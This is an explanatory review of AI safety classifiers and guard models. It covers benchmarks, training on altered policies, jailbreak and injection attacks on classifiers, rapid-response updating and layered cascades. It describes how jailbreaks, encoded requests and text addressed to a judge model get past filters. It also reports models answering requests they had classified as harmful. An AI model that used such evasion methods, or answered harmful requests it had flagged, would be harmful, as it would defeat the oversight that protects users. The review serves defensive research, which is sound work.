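Fine-tuning clearly helped on the first test, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the test's policies were new to the models. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning directly from the policy, and that reasoning takes too much time and computation to run on everything. Reviewers can read the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy.

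Two later systems try to reduce the computation that reasoning requires. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to replace most of the written analysis with ten vectors. It ran about 11 times as fast as a model of the same size that writes out its full analysis. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents another 4-billion-parameter model, which learns when to reason and when to answer immediately. On policies supplied at run time, it scored 88.2, higher than every other guard model in the comparison, but Gemma-4-26B, a general model more than six times as large and not trained as a guard, scored 88.8.

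### Training data written from a policy

Providers have few real examples of the rarest and most serious requests. Sharma and colleagues, who built Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, dealt with this by having a language model write the training data from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to block and what to allow. Martin and Roger used a similar procedure for requests about cyberattacks:

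1. A language model takes the constitution and writes 10 user personas and 200 scenarios, half of which the rules forbid and half of which they allow.
2. It writes up to 15 exchanges for each combination of persona, scenario and verdict, which came to 53,333 in all.
3. A stronger model grades each exchange, and the researchers compare the grades with the intended labels.

Each persona is meant to be plausible for both allowed and forbidden requests. For the homework helper, the same tired pupil might ask it to write an essay in one exchange and to mark one in another. A model then can't rely on the persona to tell the two kinds of request apart, just as HaloGuard's paired prompts stop a model from relying on topic.

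The procedure also has weaknesses. The model is instructed to avoid grey areas when it writes scenarios, so the data contain few requests near the boundary, where classifiers most need guidance. Synthetic requests may also differ in style from real ones, even though the model is instructed to include typos and ambiguity. A classifier trained on data from a single constitution has learned only that policy. If the policy changes, the developer can generate new data and retrain the classifier, but the effect of editing only the prompt is less clear.

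### From familiar rules to financial ones

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the financial data company Bloomberg, tested that directly. They gave five guard models a new policy in the prompt and compared each with a general model from the same family. The new policy had eight rules for financial services, on subjects such as misconduct and disclosing confidential information. They also tested the models on a familiar policy, Aegis 2.0, which covers common categories such as violence and harassment. The table gives the F1 scores.

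| Guard model | Guard, familiar policy | Guard, financial policy | General relative, familiar | General relative, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Comparing scores across the two policies is slightly unfair because the requests differ as well as the rules, and F1 depends on what share of the requests are violations. The two related models in each pair were tested on the same requests, and on the financial policy the general model scored higher in four of the five pairs. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which caught 98% of violations, but only 38% of the requests it flagged were violations.

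The guards mostly failed by missing violations. ShieldGemma-2B made almost no false alarms on the financial prompts (its precision rounds to 1.00) but caught only 48% of the violations, so a lower threshold for flagging prompts would probably have narrowed the gap. Misses were most common for the least familiar rules. Seven classifiers, including some that Liu and colleagues trained, missed an average of 57% of breaches of the rule on impartial financial advice, compared with 17% for the rule on personal data, which has a close counterpart in common safety policies.

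Granite Guardian's performance barely fell, so fine-tuning doesn't have to lead to such a large drop. But it was poor at identifying which rule a request had broken. On the financial prompts, it identified 73% of the violated categories, but only 15% of the categories it flagged were correct. It may have detected a problem with a request without linking it to a particular rule. Most guards also did badly on Young's newly written prompts, even though the policy stayed the same.

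### Whether the verdict depends on the policy

A likely reason for the drop is that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train a model to use the policy. If every training example comes with the same policy, its text can't help predict which requests are harmful, and the examples don't show how the model should answer under a different policy.

Li and colleagues tested whether verdicts depend on individual rules. They took requests that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the verdict changed to safe, as it should. It changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and in 82% when that model reasoned first. For DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to accept custom rules, it changed in 36%. When they removed the whole policy, all three judged nearly every request safe. DynaGuard's verdicts therefore depended much more on whether there was a policy than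 on which rules it contained.

Rearranging the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although it should have had no effect. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points without reasoning and did not fall with reasoning. However, DynaGuard found more violations than Qwen3-4B under the full policy, with an F1 of 56.6% compared with 26.9%. A classifier that follows the rules more closely is therefore not always better at detecting violations.

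Martin and Roger found two related failures after training general models on a single question, whether an exchange involved a cyberattack. In the first, which they call overflowing, the trained model began to flag chemical harms and misinformation when asked the same question about other material. In the second, which they call sticking, the model kept answering yes to the kinds of harm it had been trained on even when the question was changed to "Is the user French?", which it had answered correctly before training.

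Whether overflowing is a fault depends on how the provider uses the classifier. A provider that forbids every kind of harm may welcome a cyber classifier that also catches chemical requests. But if the verdict decides which specialist reviews a case, overflowing would send many cases to the wrong specialist. Sticking is harder to justify, because editing the prompt may have no effect. Further training on ordinary instructions largely removed both problems and only slightly lowered performance on the original question.

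### Training on altered policies

Liu and colleagues attack the problem at its source by varying the policy during training. They start with 24,096 labelled prompts and add one altered copy of each:

- Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If the request is forbidden, at least one category that it violates has to stay, so the label doesn't change.
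- Guideline editing uses another language model to rewrite a rule, or add one, so that a permitted request becomes forbidden. The label changes from safe to unsafe.

Suppose a request for an outline is labelled safe in the original data. In the edited copy, the same request appears under a policy that bans outlines, so it is labelled unsafe. No model can label both correctly from the request alone. In one real example, a question about whether it is fine to eat any animal becomes forbidden when a category on the treatment of animals is added to the policy.

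| Model | Training | F1, familiar policy | F1, financial policy | Precision, financial | Recall, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Altered policies too | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
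| Gemma-2-2B | Altered policies too | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The small Llama model ended up outperforming Llama-Guard-3-8B, which is eight times its size, on the financial policy. For Gemma, the method only recovered most of the performance lost in ordinary fine-tuning. Its verdicts were no better than the untuned model's, although its F1 for naming the violated rule rose from 0.19 to 0.34. On Do-Not-Answer, which contains only harmful prompts, Gemma detected 74% of prompts untuned, 64% with ordinary fine-tuning and 57% with altered policies.

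Doubling the amount of data does not by itself explain the gain on Llama. Duplicating the original examples gave an F1 of 0.67 on the financial policy, while deletion alone gave 0.77. Editing alone also gave 0.67, because the model flagged far too much. Every edited copy is labelled unsafe, so a model trained on these alone may learn to treat an unusual policy as a sign of harm. Deletion breaks that link by adding unusual policies with safe requests.

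The financial policy wasn't completely unseen either, since Liu and colleagues used 800 other prompts from the same dataset to check their models during development. They also didn't test jailbreaks. None of the altered copies turns a forbidden request into a permitted one, which is the change DynaGuard handled worst in Li and colleagues' tests, so a school that relaxes its rules would have less reason to trust this training than one that tightens them.

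### General models and specialised products

Mariaccia and colleagues compared general models with products sold or published as safety filters. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, 330 harmless ones, and several thousand jailbreaks built from the harmful requests. They gave the general models a short prompt to answer 1 if the request was harmful and 0 if it was not.

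Two column headings in the paper's main table appear to be swapped. For most systems, the average of the paper's separate figures for direct requests nearly matches the figure in the column headed "adversarial" (both are 66.5% for Lakera, a commercial filter). The table below switches the two headings.

| System | Direct requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
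| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

Every general model had a higher overall score than every product, and the paper concludes that general ability matters more than specialised training. However, the lowest-scoring general model, Mistral Large, scored 0.825 and the highest-scoring product, NeMo, scored 0.820, a difference well within the error bars. NeMo is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a longer prompt, so the ranking partly compares a newer general model with an older one. GPT-4 also had a small advantage because it helped to label the requests.

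LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are meant to detect injections and jailbreaks, not harmful topics, so a near-zero score on direct requests doesn't mean they fail at their intended task. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that real misuse takes many forms and that a benchmark should still show how a product performs outside its intended use. That is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show that the products are badly made. Better evidence for the paper's claim is that both products recognised many elaborate jailbreaks but failed on requests disguised by simple encodings. Encoded requests carry about 19% of the weight in the jailbreak figure, so LLM Guard's 79.9% is roughly what it would score by catching nearly all the other jailbreaks and none of the encoded ones.

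Llama Guard 4, which targets harmful topics, caught about 63% of direct requests on average, less than any of the general models. It caught 46.7% of requests for expert advice, more than any of the general models, including GPT-4, which caught 30%. Mariaccia and colleagues don't report Llama Guard's false positive rate, so the comparison is incomplete.

A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking a model to classify a request before asking it to reply can therefore stop requests that the model would otherwise answer.

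### Newer models and longer policies

BELLS tested models available in early 2025. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested later ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,000 conversations with policies of about 16 to 33 rules each. Each model had to list exactly the rules a conversation broke, typically five to seven. At the first level, the rules were independent. The second level added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote everything in terms of invented concepts so a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about harm.

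| Classifier | Method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
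| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These percentages understate how accurately the models judge individual rules. A classifier that judged each of 33 rules correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right about half the time. The test also doesn't measure the easier task of deciding whether to block a conversation, which is all some providers need. Language models generated the conversations and policies, and some of those models are closely related to the ones tested. The scores exclude cases where a model refused to judge, which GPT-5.5 did 7.9% of the time.

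When gpt-oss-safeguard had to apply a whole policy with interacting rules, it scored 2.0%. Its score rose to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time, with the related exceptions and conditions already gathered for it. Its main difficulty was evidently combining the rules. A provider could combine them in ordinary software, but would need to run the model about 29 times per conversation instead of once.

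The strongest models make errors also seen in simpler classifiers. At the first level, Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without checking who had made a claim or whether anyone in the conversation had rejected it. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot endorsed a statement when the chatbot had quoted or denied it. More reasoning made little difference there and helped most with the invented concepts.

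### Small changes and nearly linear scores

The adversary's method against a linear model, many small changes that all push the score the same way, also works against neural networks. For a small change δ, a network's score is approximately

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where gᵢ is the slope of the score in feature i at the point x. Near x, the slopes play the part of a linear model's weights. If no feature may change by more than ε, the score can fall by about ε × (|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which can be large when there are thousands of features. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this near-linearity is the main reason tiny changes fool networks, whereas others had blamed their complicated curves.

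The ReLU network in the six-example illustration, max(0, x₁ − 2) − max(0, x₂ − 2), gives a request at (4, 3) a score of 1. The slopes there are 1 and −1, so lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.5 each should lower the score by 1, and the score at (3.5, 3.5) is indeed 0. At (3, 1), the slope for x₂ is 0. The linear approximation there does not show that raising x₂ above 2 lowers the score, because it holds only close to the starting point.

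Text is harder to alter in this way than an image because an adversary can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel. They have to move from one token's embedding to another's, and the slope at the first may poorly predict the score at the second. For example, suppose the score along the line between two embeddings is 1 − t + 0.5t², where t = 0 is the current word and t = 2 is the nearest available replacement. The slope at t = 0 is −1, so linear extrapolation predicts a score of −1 at t = 2, but the actual score there is 1, the same as for the current word. The new text must also make sense and keep its harmful aim, which rules out most substitutions.

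None of this guarantees protection against an adversary, who can try different wordings of a request and check the verdict on each without knowing any gradients. If a guard model's weights are public, anyone can compute its gradients.

### What adversarial training covers

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data under their correct labels. In its strict form, each step of training has two parts:

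1. Within a set of permitted changes, find the one that makes the classifier most wrong on an example.
2. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on that altered example.

Attacks on image classifiers are usually limited to small changes to each pixel. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of altered images before it was trained on such images and 17.9% afterward.

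The protection covers only the permitted changes. A developer can permit small shifts in each token's embedding, which makes the score smoother, but hardly any of the shifted embeddings correspond to real text. Casadio and colleagues' cubes had the same drawback. Or the developer can permit listed changes to the text itself, such as paraphrases, role-play and misspellings. The classifier then learns about real attacks, but only of the listed kinds. LLM Guard's results on BELLS are what one would expect from a classifier trained on some kinds of jailbreak and not others, though Mariaccia and colleagues don't know how it was trained.

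Training on jailbreaks can also teach a classifier to treat the style of a jailbreak as a sign of harm. Mariaccia and colleagues found that specialised products tended to flag harmless questions written in that style. A developer can counter this by applying the same transformations to harmless requests in the training data, so that the style appears in both harmful and harmless examples.

### Text that addresses its judge

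A language model used as a classifier receives the policy, the question and the request as one sequence of tokens, and it can follow instructions in any part of that sequence, not only the part the developer wrote. A request may therefore contain text meant for the classifier instead of the assistant, such as a claim about what the policy permits. Classifiers that don't take instructions lack this weakness. A linear model on word counts, for example, treats such text as more words to add up.

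Developers mark where the request begins and ends, and they train models to give some parts of the prompt priority over others. OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss-safeguard models to follow the provider's system message over the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions over the user's. It then tested whether a user's message could make the models output something the system message had forbidden. The attempts failed in 72.8% of cases with the larger model and 51.2% with the smaller. They failed more often with the general models that gpt-oss-safeguard was built from, at 78.0% and 63.9%. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the difference. It ran these tests in ordinary chat, so they don't measure how often a user's message could change the model's classification of a request.

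Resistance to instructions in the request may conflict with flexibility. A provider wants the classifier to follow a new policy immediately but ignore anything in the request that resembles one, and both depend on how the model responds to instructions. A guard that keeps answering the question it was trained on might be harder to manipulate for the same reason that it is hard to update, although Martin and Roger's experiment on this behaviour doesn't test that. Limiting the output to a single token prevents the classifier from writing other text the user asked for, but the user may only want to change the verdict that token gives.

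## Updating a classifier after a new kind of attack appears

Adversarial training covers only the changes a developer thought to include. A developer can also accept that some new attacks will succeed at first, and try to shut each one down quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, call this approach rapid response. In general it takes four steps:

1. Notice that an attack has succeeded.
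2. Have a language model write many variants that use the same method to ask for other harmful things.
3. Update the classifier with the attack, its variants and some harmless requests.
4. Check the new version on older attacks and ordinary traffic, then deploy it.

Suppose pupils find that the homework helper will write an essay on Hamlet if they ask for a letter in which the prince discusses revenge. The developers find one such request in the logs and use a language model to write variants, such as requests for a letter in which Macbeth discusses ambition or Newton explains gravity. They label these as harmful and add them to the training data. They also add permitted requests for letters, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block every letter.

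### What an update takes for each model class

A developer can update a similarity filter just by storing a new embedding, which affects only nearby requests. In the six-example illustration, the filter missed the harmful request at (8, 6). If the developer stores that request, the filter also flags a variant at (9, 7), but a variant at (11, 8) still passes because it is more than 2 away from the stored one.

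Changing a linear rule affects requests much further away. The linear rule missed the request at (2.4, 2.6), which scores −0.2. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.3 catches that request, but also makes the rule flag a harmless one at (20, 20.1).

| Classifier | What the developer does | Computation | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity filter | Stores the new example | One embedding | Verdicts on nearby harmless requests |
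| Nearest-neighbour vote | Stores enough examples to win votes | One embedding per example | Verdicts on nearby harmless requests |
| Linear model | Refits the weights | Seconds to minutes | Any verdict |
| Tree ensemble or small network | Retrains, usually from scratch | Seconds to about an hour | Any verdict |
| Guard model | Fine-tunes | Seconds to hours | Any verdict, including on older attacks |
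| Prompted classifier | Edits the prompt or adds examples to it | None in advance | Any verdict |

If the embeddings or activations don't distinguish a new attack from harmless requests, refitting a linear model on them won't help. Fine-tuning can help because it changes these representations as well as the decision rule.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stored examples alone can improve detection. The store starts empty and gains an example whenever a check on the model's replies catches an attack that the check on requests missed. Detection rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. A few examples were enough to catch nearly all attacks built on a fixed template, but detection stayed much lower for attacks that another language model rewords each time.

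Fine-tuning can also be quick. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updated guard models on one prompt at a time. Each step took 0.6 seconds for a guard with 137 million parameters and 2.0 seconds for one with 8 billion. The small guard typically needed two steps to reach its best detection rate on other prompts using the same attack, though the slowest case took 38. These times exclude noticing the attack, writing variants and testing the result, which usually take much longer.

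### Learning from one example of each attack

Peng and colleagues compared several kinds of update on six families of jailbreak. The attacks reworded a request repeatedly, nested it in another task, told the model to follow different rules, supplied many examples of compliance, built up to the request over a conversation, or encoded it. Each family also had a variant that the defender never saw, such as one with a different encoding or surrounding task. The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by the guard model Llama Guard 2.

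The defender used the observed attacks and their generated variants in one of five ways:

- Text patterns: a language model writes search patterns that match the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts.
- Embeddings: logistic regression learns to separate the attacks from harmless prompts.
- Examples in the prompt: the guard model sees the five most similar attacks before it judges a request.
- Fine-tuning: the guard model trains on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless prompts.
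- Reminders: the system adds a short safety reminder to a request before the target model reads it.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per family, it cut the rate of successful attacks more than 240-fold on the same attacks and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Text patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same attacks, but they and the embeddings lost more of their effect on the variants. Text patterns depend on particular wording, so their loss is unsurprising.

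Even after a 15-fold cut, an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed. Peng and colleagues specified the variants in advance, and they warn that attackers who know how the response system works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, though fine-tuning added very few refusals. The harmless training prompts also came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped the fine-tuned guard, so its false positive rate on an unfamiliar source could be higher.

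All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier. Chang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and others have since tested individual ways of updating a classifier, but they did not repeat the five-way comparison, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would have as large an advantage with current models.

### Why the number of variants mattered

Peng and colleagues also changed how many variants the defender generated, again starting from one example per family. With no variants, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the familiar and unseen versions. With 1,000 attempts to write variants per family, the rate fell about ninefold, to about 1.3%. Using the strongest generating model (405 billion parameters) instead of the weakest (8 billion) cut the rate only about 1.7-fold. The other defences gained little from a stronger generator.

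When there were fewer variants, the researchers repeated them to keep the training set the same size, so the gain from more variants came from their variety, not from longer training.

Variety helps because a single example doesn't show which of its features belong to the attack. From the letter about revenge alone, a classifier might learn to flag any mention of Hamlet. Letters from Macbeth and Newton change the subject but keep the disguise, so the classifier is more likely to rely on the disguise. A modest model can often generate these variants because it only has to copy a method it has been shown. Peng and colleagues suggest several explanations for the uneven results, including that stronger models may be more likely to refuse to write attacks. Even their usual generator sometimes produced variants that no longer had a harmful aim, and these entered the training data with the wrong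 label.

A generator has to be good enough to write the attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the guard model of the security company Sangfor. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the generating models wrote that language poorly.

### Adding new attacks without losing old ones

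Sangfor's system starts with at least 30 examples of a threat, which staff confirm. Language models then write about 4,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. For a new harm topic, both halves cover that topic. If the topic is gambling, for example, the harmful half includes requests for help with gambling, and the harmless half includes requests for material that discourages it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process that the system replaced took 40 to 90 hours. In a 16-hour update, generating the data takes about five hours, checking it takes three and training takes six.

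The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, for three of the six threats that the paper follows in detail.

| New threat | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Requests disguised in symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

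Training the guard on one threat did little to improve its detection of the next, so each threat needed its own update. But the earlier gains lasted, and scores on six general benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points. The company reported these figures itself and drew most of its tests for new threats from its own traffic. The final guard also scored 92 to 97 on separately reproduced versions of three disguises.

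The guard probably kept its older abilities because each update retrains the original base model on all the data saved so far. The system deploys the retrained model only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The system also keeps some examples that the guard already classifies correctly. When Ming and colleagues trained only on the difficult examples, F1 fell by about nine points on both threats they tried.

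A guard updated only on new attacks may learn to flag everything, because the update contains no safe prompts. In Yang and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, caught all the held-out attacks but left the guard with an F1 of 0.80 on ordinary prompts. Of those 954 prompts, 640 were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would also have an F1 of about 0.80, if the score is for the unsafe class. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters, gave an F1 of 0.85. The false positive rate after the updates would show whether the fully fine-tuned guard had started to flag everything, but Yang and colleagues don't report it.

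### Retraining on the detector's own labels

If attacks change slowly, a classifier may keep up without anyone labelling new examples. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from real conversations, but about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. To simulate these, the researchers took 76 templates from a website where users voted on jailbreaks. They sampled ten a day, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes, and attached a harmful request to each. The other 900 jailbreaks came mainly from online forums.

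The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data, and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They also tried retraining the detector every week on all the requests so far, using its own verdicts as labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining with human labels also gave 99.7%.

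This works only if the current detector can already label most new attacks correctly. If it labels a new kind of attack harmless, retraining teaches it to pass similar attacks with more confidence. The dataset makes correct labeling fairly easy, because the 76 templates supply an average of about 39 jailbreaks each, so many attacks reuse a template from earlier weeks. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

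Self-labelling did worse when the researchers made the conditions less favourable. The table gives detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Human labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial data, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week of initial data, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
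| Smaller language model, one month, weekly | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Classifier on fixed activations, one month, weekly | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

In three of the five set-ups, the detector did slightly worse after retraining on its own labels than with no retraining. Most of these results come from single runs, and the fixed detector's margin of error in the main experiment was two points, so these small losses may be due to chance. The gap between retraining on human labels and retraining on the detector's own labels is more convincing. The classifier trained on fixed activations, which resembles an activation probe, did as well as full fine-tuning when its labels were correct, so on this data poor labels were a bigger problem than keeping the activations fixed.

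Piet and colleagues also tested two kinds of automatically generated attack that were missing from the dataset. Of the attacks that produced harmful replies, the retrained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Because it labeled the rest harmless, retraining it on its own labels would mostly have trained it to treat such attacks as harmless.

### Noticing the attack in time

Rapid response depends on noticing successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that a provider can identify them after the fact, and their experiments use another language model as the judge. In practice, many may go unnoticed. In Chang and colleagues' system, the check on replies caught only 15.9% of confirmed harmful cases that the check on requests had missed. Those cases were probably harder than average, because the system already had a full store of examples. Still, the system can't learn from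 attacks that both checks miss.

Another approach is to look for unusual requests. Yang and colleagues flag a request when its activations lie far from those of the training data. The method detected 95.5% of prompts from ten kinds of jailbreak, most of which look nothing like ordinary questions. When Ming and colleagues tried it on their six threats, it never detected two of the three new harm topics, because the requests were worded in ordinary language. Sangfor learns of such gaps mainly from its customers.

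Piet and colleagues' monitor instead judges a request by its effect on the model. When a reply appears harmful, the monitor separates the jailbreak from the harmful request, then tests whether the jailbreak also works with ten other harmful requests. It caught 51% of the successful attacks of one new kind and 79% of another, both of which the retrained detector mostly missed. But its false positive rate was about 1%, so people would need to check the requests it flags before using them for retraining.

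Automatic updates also give attackers a way to influence the classifier. An attacker might send requests designed to get harmless material stored as harmful, so that the classifier blocks ordinary users. Ming and colleagues require a human to confirm each new threat, partly to make their system hard to poison.

A faster update helps less when an attack takes long to notice. Suppose an attack succeeds 50 times a day and is noticed after three days. If the manual update then takes 65 hours, the middle of Sangfor's range, the attack succeeds about 285 times before the fix. A 16-hour update lowers the total to about 183, and noticing the attack after one day instead of three lowers it further to about 83.

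Eighty-three successes may be tolerable when the requests are for essays, but even one could be too many when the request is for help with a weapon. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single reply can cause substantial harm. They expect it to work better when misuse requires a long series of exchanges, or when people try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, because the provider then has a chance to respond before anyone does serious damage.

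## Running several classifiers together

Updating a classifier after an attack succeeds is not enough when even one success would be too many. A provider can also run a second classifier alongside the first, in the hope that one catches harmful requests that the other misses. How much this helps depends on how the provider combines the two and on whether they fail on the same requests.

### Cascades and ensembles

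In a cascade, a cheap classifier scores every request and sends the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier, which makes the final decision. If the first costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share p of all requests, the expected cost per request is

c₁ + p × c₂.

If the first classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the second uses 100, and the first escalates 5% of requests to the second, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per request, compared with 100 for running the second classifier on everything.

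A cascade blocks a harmful request only if both stages catch it, so the first stage needs a loose threshold. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful requests and the second would catch 80% on its own, the cascade catches between 78% and 80%.

In an ensemble, every classifier scores the request, and the system compares the average score with a threshold. If two classifiers score a request 3 and −1 and the threshold is 0, the average is 1 and the ensemble flags the request, although the second classifier alone would have allowed it. An ensemble saves no computation by itself, but a cascade can use one as its second stage.

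### Errors that overlap

Suppose two classifiers each miss 20% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. Their combined error rates depend on whether their errors are independent or fall on the same requests.

| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, same errors | Wrongly flagged, independent errors | Wrongly flagged, same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
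| Block if either flags | 4% | 20% | 1.99% | 1% |
| Block only if both flag | 36% | 20% | 0.01% | 1% |

Suppose two classifiers each miss 20% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, blocking a request when either flags it cuts misses to 4% but nearly doubles false positives. In a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, the second classifier would catch 16 more harmful requests and flag about 9,900 more harmless ones. If the classifiers always make the same errors, adding the second changes nothing. A cascade blocks a request only when both classifiers flag it, so independent errors increase its misses but eliminate almost all false positives.

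Real classifiers fall somewhere between the two extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that both miss a request as

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With 20% each, this is 4% + 16% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

A fair comparison keeps the total false positive rate fixed. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width and each classifier alone catches 80% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1%. To block on either flag and stay at 1% overall, the developer must tighten both thresholds, and the pair then misses 7.7% of harmful requests even if the errors are independent. Averaging the scores misses 1.6%, because it uses each classifier's confidence and independent errors partly cancel. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5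 within each class, averaging misses 9.1%.

### Probes as a cheap first stage

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how little compute a first stage can use. It compared linear probes, which reuse activations the main model has already computed, with separate classifiers of several sizes. The researchers trained all of them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons.

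About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous questions disguised in various ways, some of which were not in the training data. The other 2,500 came from people who had attacked an earlier system and got harmful replies. The researchers averaged the detection rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

The best probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. One of them scores every token and uses the highest running average of those scores. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which was 0.6% of the main model's size. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size.

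Cunningham and colleagues then put these lightweight classifiers in front of one as large as the main model. Using the running-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, although a first stage can only remove flags. The researchers attribute this to the two stages making uncorrelated errors. If the first stage removes many of the large classifier's false alarms but few of its correct flags, the developer can loosen the large classifier's threshold and catch more harmful requests at the same false positive rate.

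The exact savings are uncertain because Anthropic keeps the models' sizes confidential and the study uses illustrative costs. The people who wrote the 2,500 attacks were trying to defeat other classifiers, so the study doesn't measure how well the probes withstand attacks aimed at them.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result for cyberattacks. They used the probe's decision when its score was very low or very high, and sent only the requests in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompted classifier. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the error was lower than for either classifier alone. With another setting, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

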